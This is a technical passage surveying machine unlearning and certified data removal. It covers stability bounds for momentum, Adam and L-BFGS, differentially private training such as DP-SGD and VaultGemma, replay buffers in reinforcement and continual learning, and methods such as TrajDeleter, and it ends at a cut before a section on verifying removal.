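Learning theorists already study this drift for another reason. They call a training algorithm stable if replacing one training example changes the result only slightly, because a stable algorithm does about as well on new data as on its training data. The strictest version is uniform stability. It takes the largest change in the model's loss on any possible example, over all pairs of datasets that differ in one example. Proofs usually bound the distance between the two runs' weights first, and that distance is the sensitivity a certificate needs. (Replacing an example isn't quite the same as deleting it, but this usually changes only the constants.)

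Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, worked out bounds for training that uses the full dataset at every step. For T steps on n examples, with learning rate η and no gradient longer than L, the bound for plain gradient descent on a smooth convex loss is 2ηL²T/n. For momentum they could prove bounds only for quadratic losses, whose curvature is the same everywhere:

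- 4ηL²T/((1 − √β)n) for ordinary momentum, also called the heavy ball method;
- 4ηL²T²/n for Nesterov's version, which computes each gradient slightly ahead, at the point where momentum is taking the weights.

Here are the bounds for a million examples, with η = 0.01, L = 1 and β = 0.9:

| Optimiser | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Heavy ball | 0.0008 | 0.008 |
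| Nesterov | 0.04 | 4 |

Heavy ball's drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, like gradient descent's, but Nesterov's grows with the square of that number. Chen and colleagues prove that some trade-off between speed and stability is unavoidable. An optimiser that lowered the training loss very quickly and was also very stable would beat known limits on what anyone can learn from n examples.

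These bounds hold in the worst case, so a certificate for a quadratic loss, such as least-squares loss, could use them directly. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the heavy ball bound after 1,000 steps requires noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.004 per weight. That noise would cover the published weights, but the momentum total would need its own bound.

Chen and colleagues conjectured that the same bounds hold for every smooth convex loss. For Nesterov's method, they don't.

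### A gap that closes and opens again

A convex loss never has negative curvature, so a small enough step of plain gradient descent never moves two runs further apart. *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent* (Attia and Koren, 2021) showed that Nesterov's momentum can move them further apart if the curvature varies from point to point.

They illustrate this with a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and a repeating pattern of one sharply curved step and two flat ones. Suppose two runs start at rest, one unit apart, and the first step is curved just enough to bring them to the same point. Plain gradient descent would keep them together from then on. With momentum, they reach that point at different speeds, and two flat steps later they are 1.71 units apart, with their positions swapped. The next curved step brings them together again, but the difference in speed is now larger. The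 gap grows by a factor of 1.71 every three steps, so after 30 steps it is more than 200 units.

The earlier worked example had the same problem, where the weights of two runs nearly matched but their momentum totals didn't. At every third step, comparing the weights would show no difference.

Attia and Koren construct a single loss function that supplies the right curvature at the right moments. It consists of intervals that are either flat or as sharply curved as the smoothness limit allows, positioned so that the runs reach each one at the right step. On this loss, the drift grows exponentially with the number of steps. Replacing one example out of n starts a gap of about 1/n. At the rate in the illustration, a gap of one in a million would reach full size after about 77 steps.

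Ordinary momentum can also widen the gap between two runs when plain SGD would shrink it. Suppose β = 0.9 and training cycles through three minibatches with quadratic losses, two of them flat and the third with curvature 1.5/η. Plain SGD would halve the gap in every cycle, but momentum roughly doubles it. If all three minibatches had curvature 1.5/η, momentum would shrink the gap too, so the growth comes from the variation in curvature. Minibatch losses do vary in curvature, although rarely in such an unfavourable pattern.

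A certificate for all smooth convex losses has to hold for these constructions too, even if real training runs don't look like them. Attia and Koren point out that strongly convex losses are easier, because both runs soon reach the same lowest point.

### A better bound, but only on average

In May 2026, Lei, Wang and Yuan proved in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* that SGD with either kind of momentum is stable on average for smooth convex losses, with any fixed β below 1. At the same learning rate, their bound on the typical distance is about 1/(1 − β)^(3/2) times the bound for plain SGD, or about 32 times for β = 0.9. Much of that increase comes from longer steps, since with this β each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far.

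With β = 0.9, the theorem applies only if the learning rate is at most 0.0025 divided by the sharpest curvature, compared with 0.33 divided by the same curvature for plain SGD. The learning rate in the three-minibatch example is 600 times too large, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Lei and colleagues explain why their result is consistent with the exponential growth that Attia and Koren found. Attia and Koren studied the worst case for training that uses the whole dataset at every step. The new theorem covers training that uses one randomly chosen example at each step, and it averages the squared distance over the training program's random choices, over datasets drawn from the same source, and over the choice of which example to replace.

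That last average makes the theorem unsuitable for a certificate. If replacing any of 999 training examples leaves the weights unchanged, but replacing the 1,000th, an outlier, moves them by 1, the root-mean-square distance is 0.032. Noise calibrated to that distance, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, has a standard deviation of 0.15. Replacing the outlier moves the weights by more than six standard deviations, so an observer could tell from the noisy weights whether it had been in the data and be right over 99.9% of the time.

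Mu and Klabjan's proof for SGD also starts from an average and uses Markov's inequality to turn it into a bound that rarely fails. But they average only over the random choices made in training, so the chance of failure is small for every deleted example. Applying the same step to the bound from Lei and colleagues would make δ partly a measure of the share of people for whom the certificate fails. Those people would tend to have unusual records and may have the best reasons to withdraw them.

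According to Lei and colleagues, an earlier worst-case bound covers SGD with heavy ball momentum on strongly convex losses, but only if the momentum coefficient β is tiny. With a largest curvature of 1, a smallest curvature of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, β would have to be below 0.0004, whereas developers typically use 0.9.

### The certificate for L-BFGS

Stewart's paper on online L-BFGS, the source of the earlier experiments with curvature pairs, tries to certify the whole training state. Write Δ for the distance between the actual and counterfactual states, counting both the weights and the curvature memory. The proof rests on one inequality per step:

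Δ_next ≤ ρΔ + disturbance

The disturbance is whatever a deleted example adds at that step, and ρ is a contraction factor below 1. Applying the inequality repeatedly bounds the final distance, and that bound goes into the usual formula for Gaussian noise.

For example, suppose ρ = 0.99 and a deleted example disturbed the state by 0.01 at a step 200 steps ago. The remaining distance is at most 0.0013, so at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the noise needs a standard deviation of about 0.0065. If ρ were 1.01, the distance could be 0.073, and the noise would have to be over 50 times as large.

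The result therefore depends on ρ being below 1, which Stewart assumes but doesn't prove. The other assumptions (strong convexity, smoothness, bounded gradients and bounded curvature estimates) don't obviously imply it. Suppose the two runs differ only in one recent curvature pair. The next update keeps that pair in memory unchanged and uses it to choose a direction, so the weights then differ too. The distance between the runs might still shrink at every step under a suitable measure, but the theorem doesn't specify one. In Stewart's simulations, the distance sometimes grew for a while after a deletion.

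It's also unclear whether the noise is added to the weights alone or also to the curvature memory. The text describes adding it to the "parameter state", which suggests the weights, but in the theorem it is added to the joint state of weights and curvature memory. If only the weights receive noise, the certificate can't cover a saved checkpoint, because the curvature pairs would still differ between the two runs.

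Adding noise to the pairs can also flip the sign of the estimated curvature. Suppose a model has one weight, and a stored pair records that the weight moved by 0.01 and its gradient rose by 0.005, for an estimated curvature of 0.5. With independent noise of 0.0065 on each number, the two would have opposite signs about a quarter of the time. The estimated curvature would then be negative, which violates the theorem's assumption about the curvature estimates. The certificate would still hold for the noisy state, but the next few updates could be badly wrong.

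A simpler repair would be to add noise to the weights and empty the curvature memory, so that the memory holds nothing about the deleted example. But the proof would still have to bound the gap in the weights, which the old pairs helped to create.

Stewart suspects that similar certificates are possible for other optimisers whose states don't drift too far apart. No published certificate seems to follow heavy ball momentum or Adam through training in this way.

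### Why Adam is harder still

Adam's division by √v makes a small gap between two runs hard to control. Only the gradient's sign matters at the first step, so runs with gradients of 0.00001 and −0.00001 end up almost 2η apart after it. The constant ε in Adam's formula limits this effect, but with common settings (η = 0.001, ε = 10⁻⁸), a difference between gradients can still produce a difference in the weights 100,000 times as large.

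Adam's steps have a limited size, which gives a crude bound on how far apart two runs can end up. If each step moves a weight by at most about η, two runs of 1,000 steps with η = 0.001 can end up about 2 apart in every weight. For a billion weights, that is a Euclidean distance of roughly 63,000, which is too large to be useful for a certificate.

*SAUL* (2026) keeps separate AdamW states for forgetting and retaining steps, much as Zhong and colleagues do, but this doesn't limit the influence left over from the original training.

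### Certificates that ignore the optimiser

A developer who trained with Adam can still get a certificate if the proof doesn't depend on how the weights were reached.

Certificates can cover these optimisers fairly easily when the loss is strongly convex. The noise rule from Doikov and Koloskova requires only that the final weights lie within a known distance of the minimum of the loss on the retained data. That distance is at most the length of this loss's gradient at the final weights divided by its smallest curvature, so a program can check it without knowing the path training took. For example, if the smallest curvature is 0.01 and the gradient has length 0.0001, the weights are within 0.01 of the minimum. An engineer could reach such weights with Adam, momentum or any other optimiser, then add the noise and discard the optimiser state.

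To make up for the missing stability bound in neural networks, one version of Koloskova and colleagues' method crudely shortens the vector of trained weights to a set limit C whenever it is longer than that. Any two models are then at most 2C apart, whichever optimiser produced them.

The simplest way to get a certificate would be to add enough noise in a single step to hide a distance of 2C. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise on each weight would need a standard deviation of about 9.7C. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector would be almost 10,000 times as long as the weight vector. Koloskova and colleagues therefore spread the noise over many steps.

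The certificate doesn't cover the Adam averages from the original run, so the developer has to discard them before any further training.

### Adding the noise before the optimiser

Differentially private training avoids the whole problem of following the optimiser, because it adds noise before the optimiser receives anything. Each step of the standard method, DP-SGD, works like this:

1. Draw a random minibatch.
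2. Compute each example's gradient separately, and shorten any that is longer than a limit C.
3. Add up the shortened gradients, and add Gaussian noise to the sum.
4. Give the noisy result to the optimiser.

This clipping limits what one example can contribute to a step, and the noise partly hides that contribution. The optimiser calculates momentum's total, Adam's two averages and the new weights from the noisy gradients, so they can't contain more information about an example than those gradients do. Hudişteanu and colleagues use this argument for their private version of MicroAdam. Its gradient buffer and leftover small entries need no separate analysis because the numbers stored in them already contain noise.

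The next step uses the training data again, so it reveals a little more. A privacy accountant, a program that adds up these privacy losses, gives a total ε and δ for the run. The standard accounting assumes that an observer sees the result of every step, so the total covers the final weights, the optimiser state and every checkpoint, for any loss function and any optimiser.

This amounts to unlearning in advance. If someone asks to remove an example, the developer can leave the model alone, because it was already hard to distinguish from one trained without the example. Requests made in reaction to the published model do no extra harm, since the model doesn't change in response.

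If a program updated v from the raw gradients and added noise only to the final step, the saved v would have no protection. The same goes for anything else computed directly from the data, such as the running averages in batch-normalisation layers.

### What the noise does to Adam

The noise can stop Adam from adapting its steps to each weight. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 0.01 and 0.001. Without noise, Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so both weights move by about η a step. With added noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average squared gradient is about 0.01 for both weights, almost all of it from the noise. Adam then divides both gradients by about 0.1, so the weights move by about 0.1η and 0.01η a step, much as they would under SGD with momentum.

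The noise level is public, so a method called DP-AdamBC subtracts the expected contribution of the noise from v. Private MicroAdam instead uses only the largest entries of each gradient, where the noise matters less. Hudişteanu and colleagues compared the accuracy of these methods on CIFAR-10, with δ = 10⁻⁵:

| ε | DP-SGD | DP-Adam | DP-AdamBC | Private MicroAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.4% | 51.7% | 53.6% | 50.5% |
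| 4 | 62.0% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 62.2% |
| 8 | 71.0% | 65.5% | 65.7% | 71.4% |

Even ε = 8 is a weak guarantee, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of almost 3,000. With the same ε, their method reached 38.1% on ImageNet.

Starting from a model pretrained without privacy gives much better results, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. At ε = 8, the best such model scored 97.1% on CIFAR-10 and 83.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 98.5% and 90.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

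### A language model trained this way

Google researchers have applied the method to the entire pretraining of VaultGemma (VaultGemma Team, 2025), a language model with a billion weights, trained on the 13 trillion tokens previously used for Gemma 2. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. An observer who starts with even odds on whether a given sequence was in the data can become at most 88% sure.

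The noise at each step has a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the largest contribution a single sequence can make. Most of the protection comes from random sampling, because this much noise would protect a sequence poorly if the observer knew which minibatches contained it. The data contain roughly 12.7 billion sequences and a minibatch contains about 518,000, so each sequence has a chance of about 1 in 25,000 of being used at any step. Over 100,000 steps, each sequence is used about four times, and the observer doesn't know when.

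This conflicts with exact re-execution, which requires a log of every minibatch. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover that log, and someone with both the log and the checkpoints could learn more than ε = 2 allows. A developer who wants both kinds of guarantee would have to keep the log very secure.

The minibatches are huge so that the summed gradients can outweigh the noise. Across a billion weights, the noise vector is about 19,000 times the maximum length of one clipped gradient. The sum of 518,000 gradients can be much longer than the noise vector, but the sum of a few thousand can't.

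Even so, the model is much weaker than ordinary models of its size:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

The VaultGemma researchers put private training about five years behind ordinary training. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Gemma 3 was trained with a newer recipe than VaultGemma, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

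They also tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised passages, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some exactly or almost exactly.

### Ten deletions, not one

The bound of ε = 2 compares models that differ in one sequence. For ten deleted sequences, the general rule for groups multiplies ε by ten, to 20. Probabilities can then differ by a factor of 485 million, and the permitted chance of failure rises from about one in ten billion to nearly 1%. The proof therefore no longer gives a useful bound on how close the model is to one retrained without all ten.

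If ten unrelated people each supplied one sequence, each person keeps the original protection of ε = 2, however many of the others withdraw. The larger ε for the group matters when the deleted sequences contain the same information, or when the developer has promised to match a model retrained without the whole group.

A document of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, so the guarantee may be of no use for a single long article. Some documents also appear up to seven times in the training data, although the number is below three for most sources. The VaultGemma accounting treats each copy as a separate sequence, so seven copies of a short document give ε = 14.

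To keep ε at 2 for any group of 100 sequences, training would need ε = 0.02 per sequence, which would require much more noise. A more practical policy might be to count deletions and retrain when the total passes a preset limit.

### Choices made by looking at the data

The accounting covers the final training run, but people usually look at the data before it starts. The VaultGemma researchers chose their final settings using a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss for different settings. To fit it, they tried seven learning rates and five lengths of training for each combination of model size and noise level. Their accounting doesn't include these runs or the tokeniser, which developers had built earlier without privacy protection.

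Tuning can leak information even if every run is private on its own. Suppose a developer trains with two learning rates, measures the loss on the training data without noise, and publishes the better model. If the deleted example decides the comparison, the published learning rate reveals that it was in the training data. One sequence among billions is very unlikely to change the result, so this may matter little for VaultGemma, but it could matter a lot with a few hundred medical records. The developer can avoid the leak by choosing settings on unrelated public data, or by adding noise to the comparison and counting it in the total privacy loss.

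### Does hiding the intermediate steps help?

The standard accounting assumes that observers see every step, so it is pessimistic for a company that publishes only its final weights. A tighter bound would allow less noise for the same ε.

Such bounds exist for convex losses. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) proves one for plain SGD with noise added at every step. If no step pushes two runs further apart, the noise from later steps keeps hiding the earlier difference between them. After T more steps, the difference is as well hidden as if a single step had added √T times as much noise. For an example used 10,000 steps before the end of training, this is equivalent to 100 times as much noise. Unlike the guarantee for VaultGemma, this one doesn't need the order of the examples to be secret.

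That result covers a single pass through the data. The standard bound grows in proportion to the number of passes. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, proved that for strongly convex losses the bound can level off instead, because contraction shrinks the effect of earlier passes. In one of their examples, all the earlier passes together contribute at most as much as about 2.4 passes, even if there were hundreds.

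Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, and *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) proves that no such result can hold for all non-convex losses. The proof constructs a loss that makes the weight store a record of the training run.

The model has one weight. Its leading digits hold a running total of the evidence about whether a particular record is in the data, and its trailing digits hold the latest noisy update. The loss is designed so that each gradient step adds the evidence from the latest update to the running total and clears the trailing digits for the next one. Each example in the minibatch contributes only a tiny part of this change, so clipping doesn't interfere. Someone who sees only the final weight can therefore recover nearly all the evidence from the intermediate steps.

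Annamalai checked this by training 10,000 times, half the time with the record and half without. The measured leakage matched the standard bound at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10, so hiding the steps had not improved privacy.

No developer would use this loss, and ordinary networks may well leak less. Attacks on the final weights of ordinary networks usually recover less than the standard bound permits, but stronger attacks may exist. Annamalai leaves open whether common losses have some property that would support a better proof. Until someone finds one, a developer training a neural network has to use the bound that assumes every step is visible. That bound requires more noise for the same guarantee, but it also protects the checkpoints and the optimiser state, while the better bounds for convex losses protect only what an observer sees at the end of training.

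## What if the example was in a replay buffer?

In the cases so far, the training data were fixed before training began. Some learners instead collect data during training and keep old records in a replay buffer, from which they repeatedly draw training batches. Deleting a record from the buffer is easy, but the record may already have changed the values the learner trains towards and which records it collected later.

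### Two kinds of replay buffer

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, using a rule called a policy to choose its actions. At each step it observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. It stores these four items as one transition in a replay buffer, and trains on random batches from the buffer. Once the buffer is full, each new transition replaces the oldest.

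Suppose the buffer holds a million transitions and the agent trains on a batch of 32 after every four steps. Each transition then stays in the buffer for a million steps, during which the agent makes 250,000 updates and draws eight million samples. On average, the agent uses each transition about eight times, and the chance that it never uses a particular one is about e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. A bigger buffer wouldn't change this, because the agent would keep each transition for longer but draw it less often.

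The eight uses are about 31,000 updates apart on average. Since a squared gradient almost disappears from Adam's v within about 4,600 updates, the optimiser state usually contains little direct trace of the transition. But the transition is still in the buffer, and the agent may draw it again at any time.

Continual learning uses replay buffers for a different reason: to keep a network from losing old skills as it learns a series of tasks. Because data from earlier tasks is usually unavailable, some methods keep a few examples from each task and mix them into later training. Most examples never enter the buffer, so an example that someone asks to delete may not be there, even though all the examples affected the weights.

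### What remains after the record is deleted

In reinforcement learning, deleting a transition from the replay buffer does not change the weights or optimiser state. The deleted reward can also still influence the training targets of other transitions.

Many agents estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward they expect after taking action a in state s. For each transition, training moves this estimate towards a target:

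r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The target depends partly on the agent's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping.

Suppose the deleted transition was the only one that started in state B. It earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode, so the agent learned that B is worth 10. A retained transition leads from state A to B with no reward, so with γ = 0.9 its target is 9. Another leads from state Z to A, so its target is 8.1.

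After the deletion, no transition in the buffer corrects the value of B, so further training on the retained data keeps A at 9 and Z at 8.1. If all values started at zero, they would still be zero in the counterfactual run. Unlike the labels in an ordinary classifier, the targets here depend on what the model has learned, so training on retained data can preserve the influence of deleted data. If the buffer held other transitions from B, they would correct its value, and the correction would spread to A and Z. In a neural network, training on similar states might also change B's value, though not necessarily to zero.

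Some agents calculate their targets with a target network, which is an older copy of the weights. An engineer who restores clean weights has to replace that copy too, or the next few targets will reintroduce the deleted transition's influence. Some buffers also give each transition a priority, so that the agent more often draws those it predicted badly. The deleted transition may have affected those predictions, and therefore the priorities of the transitions that remain.

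Some continual-learning methods store the network's outputs along with each example and train later versions of the network to reproduce those outputs. Outputs stored after the network learned the deleted task may reflect that task, even if the examples come from other tasks.

An empty store is therefore poor evidence of removal, as Stewart also found with curvature pairs.

### When the deleted experience affected later data

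The hardest case is a record that changed the agent's policy, because the policy determines what data the agent collects next.

Suppose a service recommends one of two films, X or Y, to ten users in turn. It picks the film with the higher average rating so far, counts an untried film as 0.5, and picks X in a tie. User 1 rates X at 0, so the service offers Y to user 2. The other nine users rate Y at 0.6, so the service keeps recommending it.

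User 1 then withdraws. The remaining log has nine ratings of Y and none of X, so a service retrained on it recommends Y. But without user 1, user 2 would have been offered X. If the other nine would all have rated X at 1, the service would have kept recommending X and never tried Y. The log can't show this, because those nine users never rated X.

A developer has to choose between several counterfactual runs:

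| Counterfactual run | What it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the retained log | The log | The deleted record may have affected which data are in it |
| Train again in a simulator | A simulator and a rule for its random events | The simulator may not match the real world |
| Collect new data | Access to the real environment or to willing users | The environment or the users may have changed |

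Chourasia and Shah's example, in which people withdrew because of a published model, has the same ambiguity. Retraining an agent that learned a video game is straightforward with a simulator, though it may take a lot of computation. With a medical or recommendation system, it may be impossible to find out what people would have done.

Language models can also generate their own training data, for example by answering a set of questions and then training on the answers that score well. If a deleted example changed the model early on, it may have changed the later answers too. Searching those answers for the deleted text might not reveal this influence, since in Xu's experiments a preference for owls passed between models through bare numbers. If a program scores the answers, the developer can return to a clean checkpoint and have the model write new ones. If people scored them, they would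 have to score the new ones too.

The guarantee from differentially private training can in principle extend to data the model generates later, because the weights that produce it already contain noise. Any sampling priorities computed from the deleted record also need protection.

Retraining on the log without the deleted record fully removes its influence if that record couldn't have affected the others. *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives certificates for this case. The learner uses a fixed log of past rewards to choose the best of several options. To unlearn records, it either recalculates each option's average reward without them or adds noise to hide their effect. The proofs assume that the number of records for each option was fixed in advance, or that an unchanging policy chose the options at random. They also assume that deletion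 requests don't depend on the rewards. The proofs don't cover the film service, because user 1's rating determined what everyone else saw.

### An exact method for small problems

*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) does cover data that depend on the policy. Each user takes part in one episode, a short series of steps. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and how often each next state followed, and it adds up the rewards. It stores these sums in a binary tree, where each user has a leaf and each node above holds the sum of the leaves below it. The agent adds Gaussian noise to every node and calculates its policies only from the noisy sums.

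To delete a user, the program replaces her with a dummy user:

1. It corrects the true sums in her leaf and every node above it. With a million users, that is about 20 nodes.
2. At each of these nodes, it compares how likely the old noisy value is under the new sum and under the old one. If it is at least as likely under the new sum, the program keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
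3. If it keeps every noisy value, all the later policies stay the same. The later users would have seen the same recommendations, so their data can stay too.
4. If it rejects a value, it draws a valid replacement by reflecting the old one and runs the learning again from the next user affected.

In the film example, if the averages had enough noise, user 1's rating would rarely change what user 2 was offered. When it did, the program would have to start again from that point.

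After this procedure, the stored tree and the policies have exactly the same probability distribution as if training had used the dummy user from the start. The chance of having to rerun the learning depends on a setting ρ, which limits how much one user can change the distribution of results. With ρ = 0.01 and a million users, that chance is at most about 6%.

For episodes of ten steps, these settings require noise with a standard deviation of about 1,700 on each stored count, so the agent needs many thousands of observations before it can rely on a count. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that any agent with this kind of stability must lose some performance, and that the loss grows as ρ shrinks. Storage also grows in proportion to the number of users. With 100 states, ten actions and ten steps, each node holds about a million numbers.

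When the program rejects a value, it needs the responses that later users would have given to different recommendations. The proof assumes each user has a fixed response to every possible series of actions. A real company would have to ask those users to take part again, or find new ones.

The method also works only for "tabular" problems, which have a limited list of states and actions. The agent recalculates each policy from the sums, so there is no momentum or Adam average to correct. Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave open whether exact removal is possible for agents that must generalise across large or continuous sets of states, as neural networks do. Approximate guarantees exist for some simpler online learners. For instance, *Online Learning and Unlearning* (2025) adds noise to online gradient descent and proves limits on the extra loss when the losses are convex.

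### TrajDeleter, step by step

In *TRAJDELETER*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2024) work with neural networks but don't prove removal. They study offline reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded trajectories (sequences of transitions) instead of collecting its own. They want an agent that behaves as if it had trained only on the retained trajectories.

TrajDeleter starts from the trained agent and has two phases. The first, called forgetting, lasts 8,000 steps. It changes the policy to lower the reward predicted for states from the deleted trajectories and raise it for states from the retained ones. The second, convergence training, lasts 2,000 steps and uses only retained trajectories. It moves the agent's value estimates back towards those of the original agent and adjusts the policy to match. Together the phases take 1% as many steps as retraining.

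Gong and colleagues tested TrajDeleter on three simulated robots, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, which learn to move forward as fast as possible. They used six learning algorithms and deleted 1% or 5% of the trajectories. They compared TrajDeleter with retraining, with fine-tuning on the retained data, and with fine-tuning after giving the deleted trajectories random rewards.

To check for removal, they built an audit called TrajAuditor. It fine-tunes the original agent on all the data to make five "shadow" agents, which have certainly seen the deleted trajectories. It then compares how the shadow agents and the unlearned agent value the states along each trajectory, including slightly altered versions of those states. If the unlearned agent's values are a statistical outlier, the audit counts the trajectory as forgotten. The table shows the percentage of deleted trajectories that it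 still counted as training data, averaged over the six algorithms and both deletion sizes:

| Task | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Random rewards | TrajDeleter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.7 | 73.8 | 51.6 | 7.4 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.6 | 49.2 | 27.7 | 0.5 |
| Walker2D | 1.9 | 60.1 | 33.2 | 9.5 |

TrajDeleter took a little over three minutes per task, compared with about 200 minutes for retraining, and its agents' average rewards were within about 2% of the retrained agents'. Nearly all the failures came from one learning algorithm, PLAS-P, on Hopper and Walker2D, where the audit still detected 40% to 61% of the deleted trajectories.

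TrajDeleter also repaired agents trained on deliberately corrupted trajectories. The corruption had lowered average reward on the Hopper task by 37%, and unlearning restored it to the level of an agent trained on clean data. This is good evidence that the method can undo damage to an agent's performance.

The audit is weaker evidence of removal. TrajDeleter lowers the agent's expected reward in the deleted states, and the audit checks whether that expected reward has become unusual. An agent could pass because its expected reward is far too low, even if a retrained agent's would be high in the same states. That may well happen here, since the deleted and retained trajectories came from the same policies and are probably similar.

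The updates can also preserve the deleted data's influence. During the forgetting phase, the value network still trains on the whole dataset, including the deleted rewards. The second phase copies value estimates from the original agent, and bootstrapping may have carried those rewards into the estimates for retained states. In the earlier example, this would move A back towards 9. The paper's theorem is about whether the agent's values approach the best possible ones, and doesn't limit how far they can be from a retrained agent's values.

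### Is performing badly the same as forgetting?

Gong and colleagues took their idea of forgetting from *Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which is about removing whole environments, such as one maze out of several. The paper defines forgetting an environment as performing worse in it, and acknowledges that this may not match retraining.

They propose two methods. In the first, the agent explores the unwanted maze at random, then trains to expect as little reward as possible there while keeping its expectations elsewhere the same. In the second, the developer changes the maze, perhaps by adding obstacles, and trains the agent in the altered version. A second learning program chooses the changes and earns rewards for altering the agent's behaviour in the unwanted maze while preserving its performance in the others.

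To test the result, an attacker watches the agent's behaviour and tries to reconstruct the maze. This test makes sense if the owner wants to hide the location of a restricted room. But an agent trained only on other mazes might still cross the deleted one fairly well using general skills. An agent that does unusually badly there doesn't match the counterfactual run, and its failure could reveal that someone asked for the maze to be removed.

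*Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) makes the same objection to an earlier continual-learning method that maximised errors on the deleted task. If a retained task would have helped with the deleted one, random guesses on the deleted task are suspicious.

### Keeping removable tasks separate

Exact removal is especially difficult in continual learning because, as *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (2025) points out, the learner no longer has the earlier datasets. It therefore can't simply retrain. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by having users say in advance which tasks they might want removed.

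Their system keeps a main network for permanent tasks. For each temporary task, it copies the main network and trains the copy. If the user asks the system to forget the task, it deletes the copy and the task's stored examples. If the user decides to keep the task, the system trains the main network to reproduce the copy's outputs, and the task can no longer be removed by deleting the copy and the examples.

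Removal is exact as long as nothing from a temporary task reaches another network. The paper's text implies that only permanent tasks are rehearsed, but its printed algorithm also includes stored examples from temporary tasks in rehearsal, so following it literally would break the guarantee.

In the experiments, networks learned up to five image-classification tasks and then forgot two of them. Liu and colleagues compared their outputs on the deleted tasks with those of networks that had never learned them. The "in range" columns show how often the difference was no larger than the biggest difference between two networks that had never learned the tasks. DER++ is an ordinary method that stores old examples and outputs:

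| Benchmark | DER++, in range | Separate networks, in range | DER++, accuracy | Separate networks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 0% | 96% | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 0% | 100% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 60% | 92% | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 0% | 96% | 66.7% | 63.9% |

For DER++, Liu and colleagues deleted the stored examples of the unwanted task, but they also trained the network to give every label equal probability on that task. Some of the difference may come from this extra training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the stored examples.

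The separate networks lose little accuracy, but the system needs a full extra network for every temporary task. It also can't remove a single example from a permanent task.

### A certificate for continual learning without replay

*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) certifies the removal of tasks that nobody marked in advance. It preserves old skills without a replay buffer by adding a penalty on moving the weights, (λ/2)‖w − w_prev‖², where w_prev is the weights after training on the previous task.

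The proof requires λ to be large enough to outweigh any downward curvature in the loss. Each task then has a single best set of weights, and the proof assumes that training reaches it. The optimiser's history within a task therefore doesn't matter, and one task affects the next only through w_prev.

If the loss has curvature of at least μ, each later retained task multiplies the bound on a deleted task's influence by

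λ/(μ + λ)

With λ = 1, the bound falls to 15% of its original size after 20 tasks if μ = 0.1, but grows about eightfold if μ = −0.1. The simplest method relies on the example's influence fading and adds enough noise to hide what remains, so it works poorly for recent tasks. A second method stores curvature information for each task and uses it to calculate a correction, much like the stored corrections for SGD.

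Hu and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-100, divided into 30 tasks, by training the last three layers of a pretrained network:

| Method | Time | Peak GPU memory | Distance from retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 951 s | 932 MB | 0 |
| Fading only | 261 s | 974 MB | 0.084 |
| Correction, fuller curvature estimate | 269 s | 5,679 MB | 0.009 |
| Correction, one curvature number per weight | 284 s | 1,130 MB | 0.009 |

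The corrections come much closer to the retrained weights and still take less than a third of the time. However, the certificate depends on limits on the loss's slope and curvature, which Hu and colleagues had to estimate for this network. The guarantee also doesn't cover the pretrained layers.

The basic certificates cover only the published model, while the system continues training from a noise-free internal copy. This is a serious limitation in continual learning, where new tasks keep arriving. Adhikari and Kumaravelu (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, found that tasks removed by conventional methods could resurface when the network learned new ones. Their method reduced this problem in image experiments but has no certificate. Hu and colleagues also provide versions of their methods that certify the internal model.

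## Can anyone check that the influence is gone?

Someone who asks a company to remove her data usually gets a message that the work is done, and perhaps a new version of the model. A certificate won't show her that the data was removed, because it is a proof about an algorithm and she can't see whether the company ran that algorithm. She could inspect the model's final weights, test its behavior, or ask for records of how the company produced it.

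### The same weights from different data

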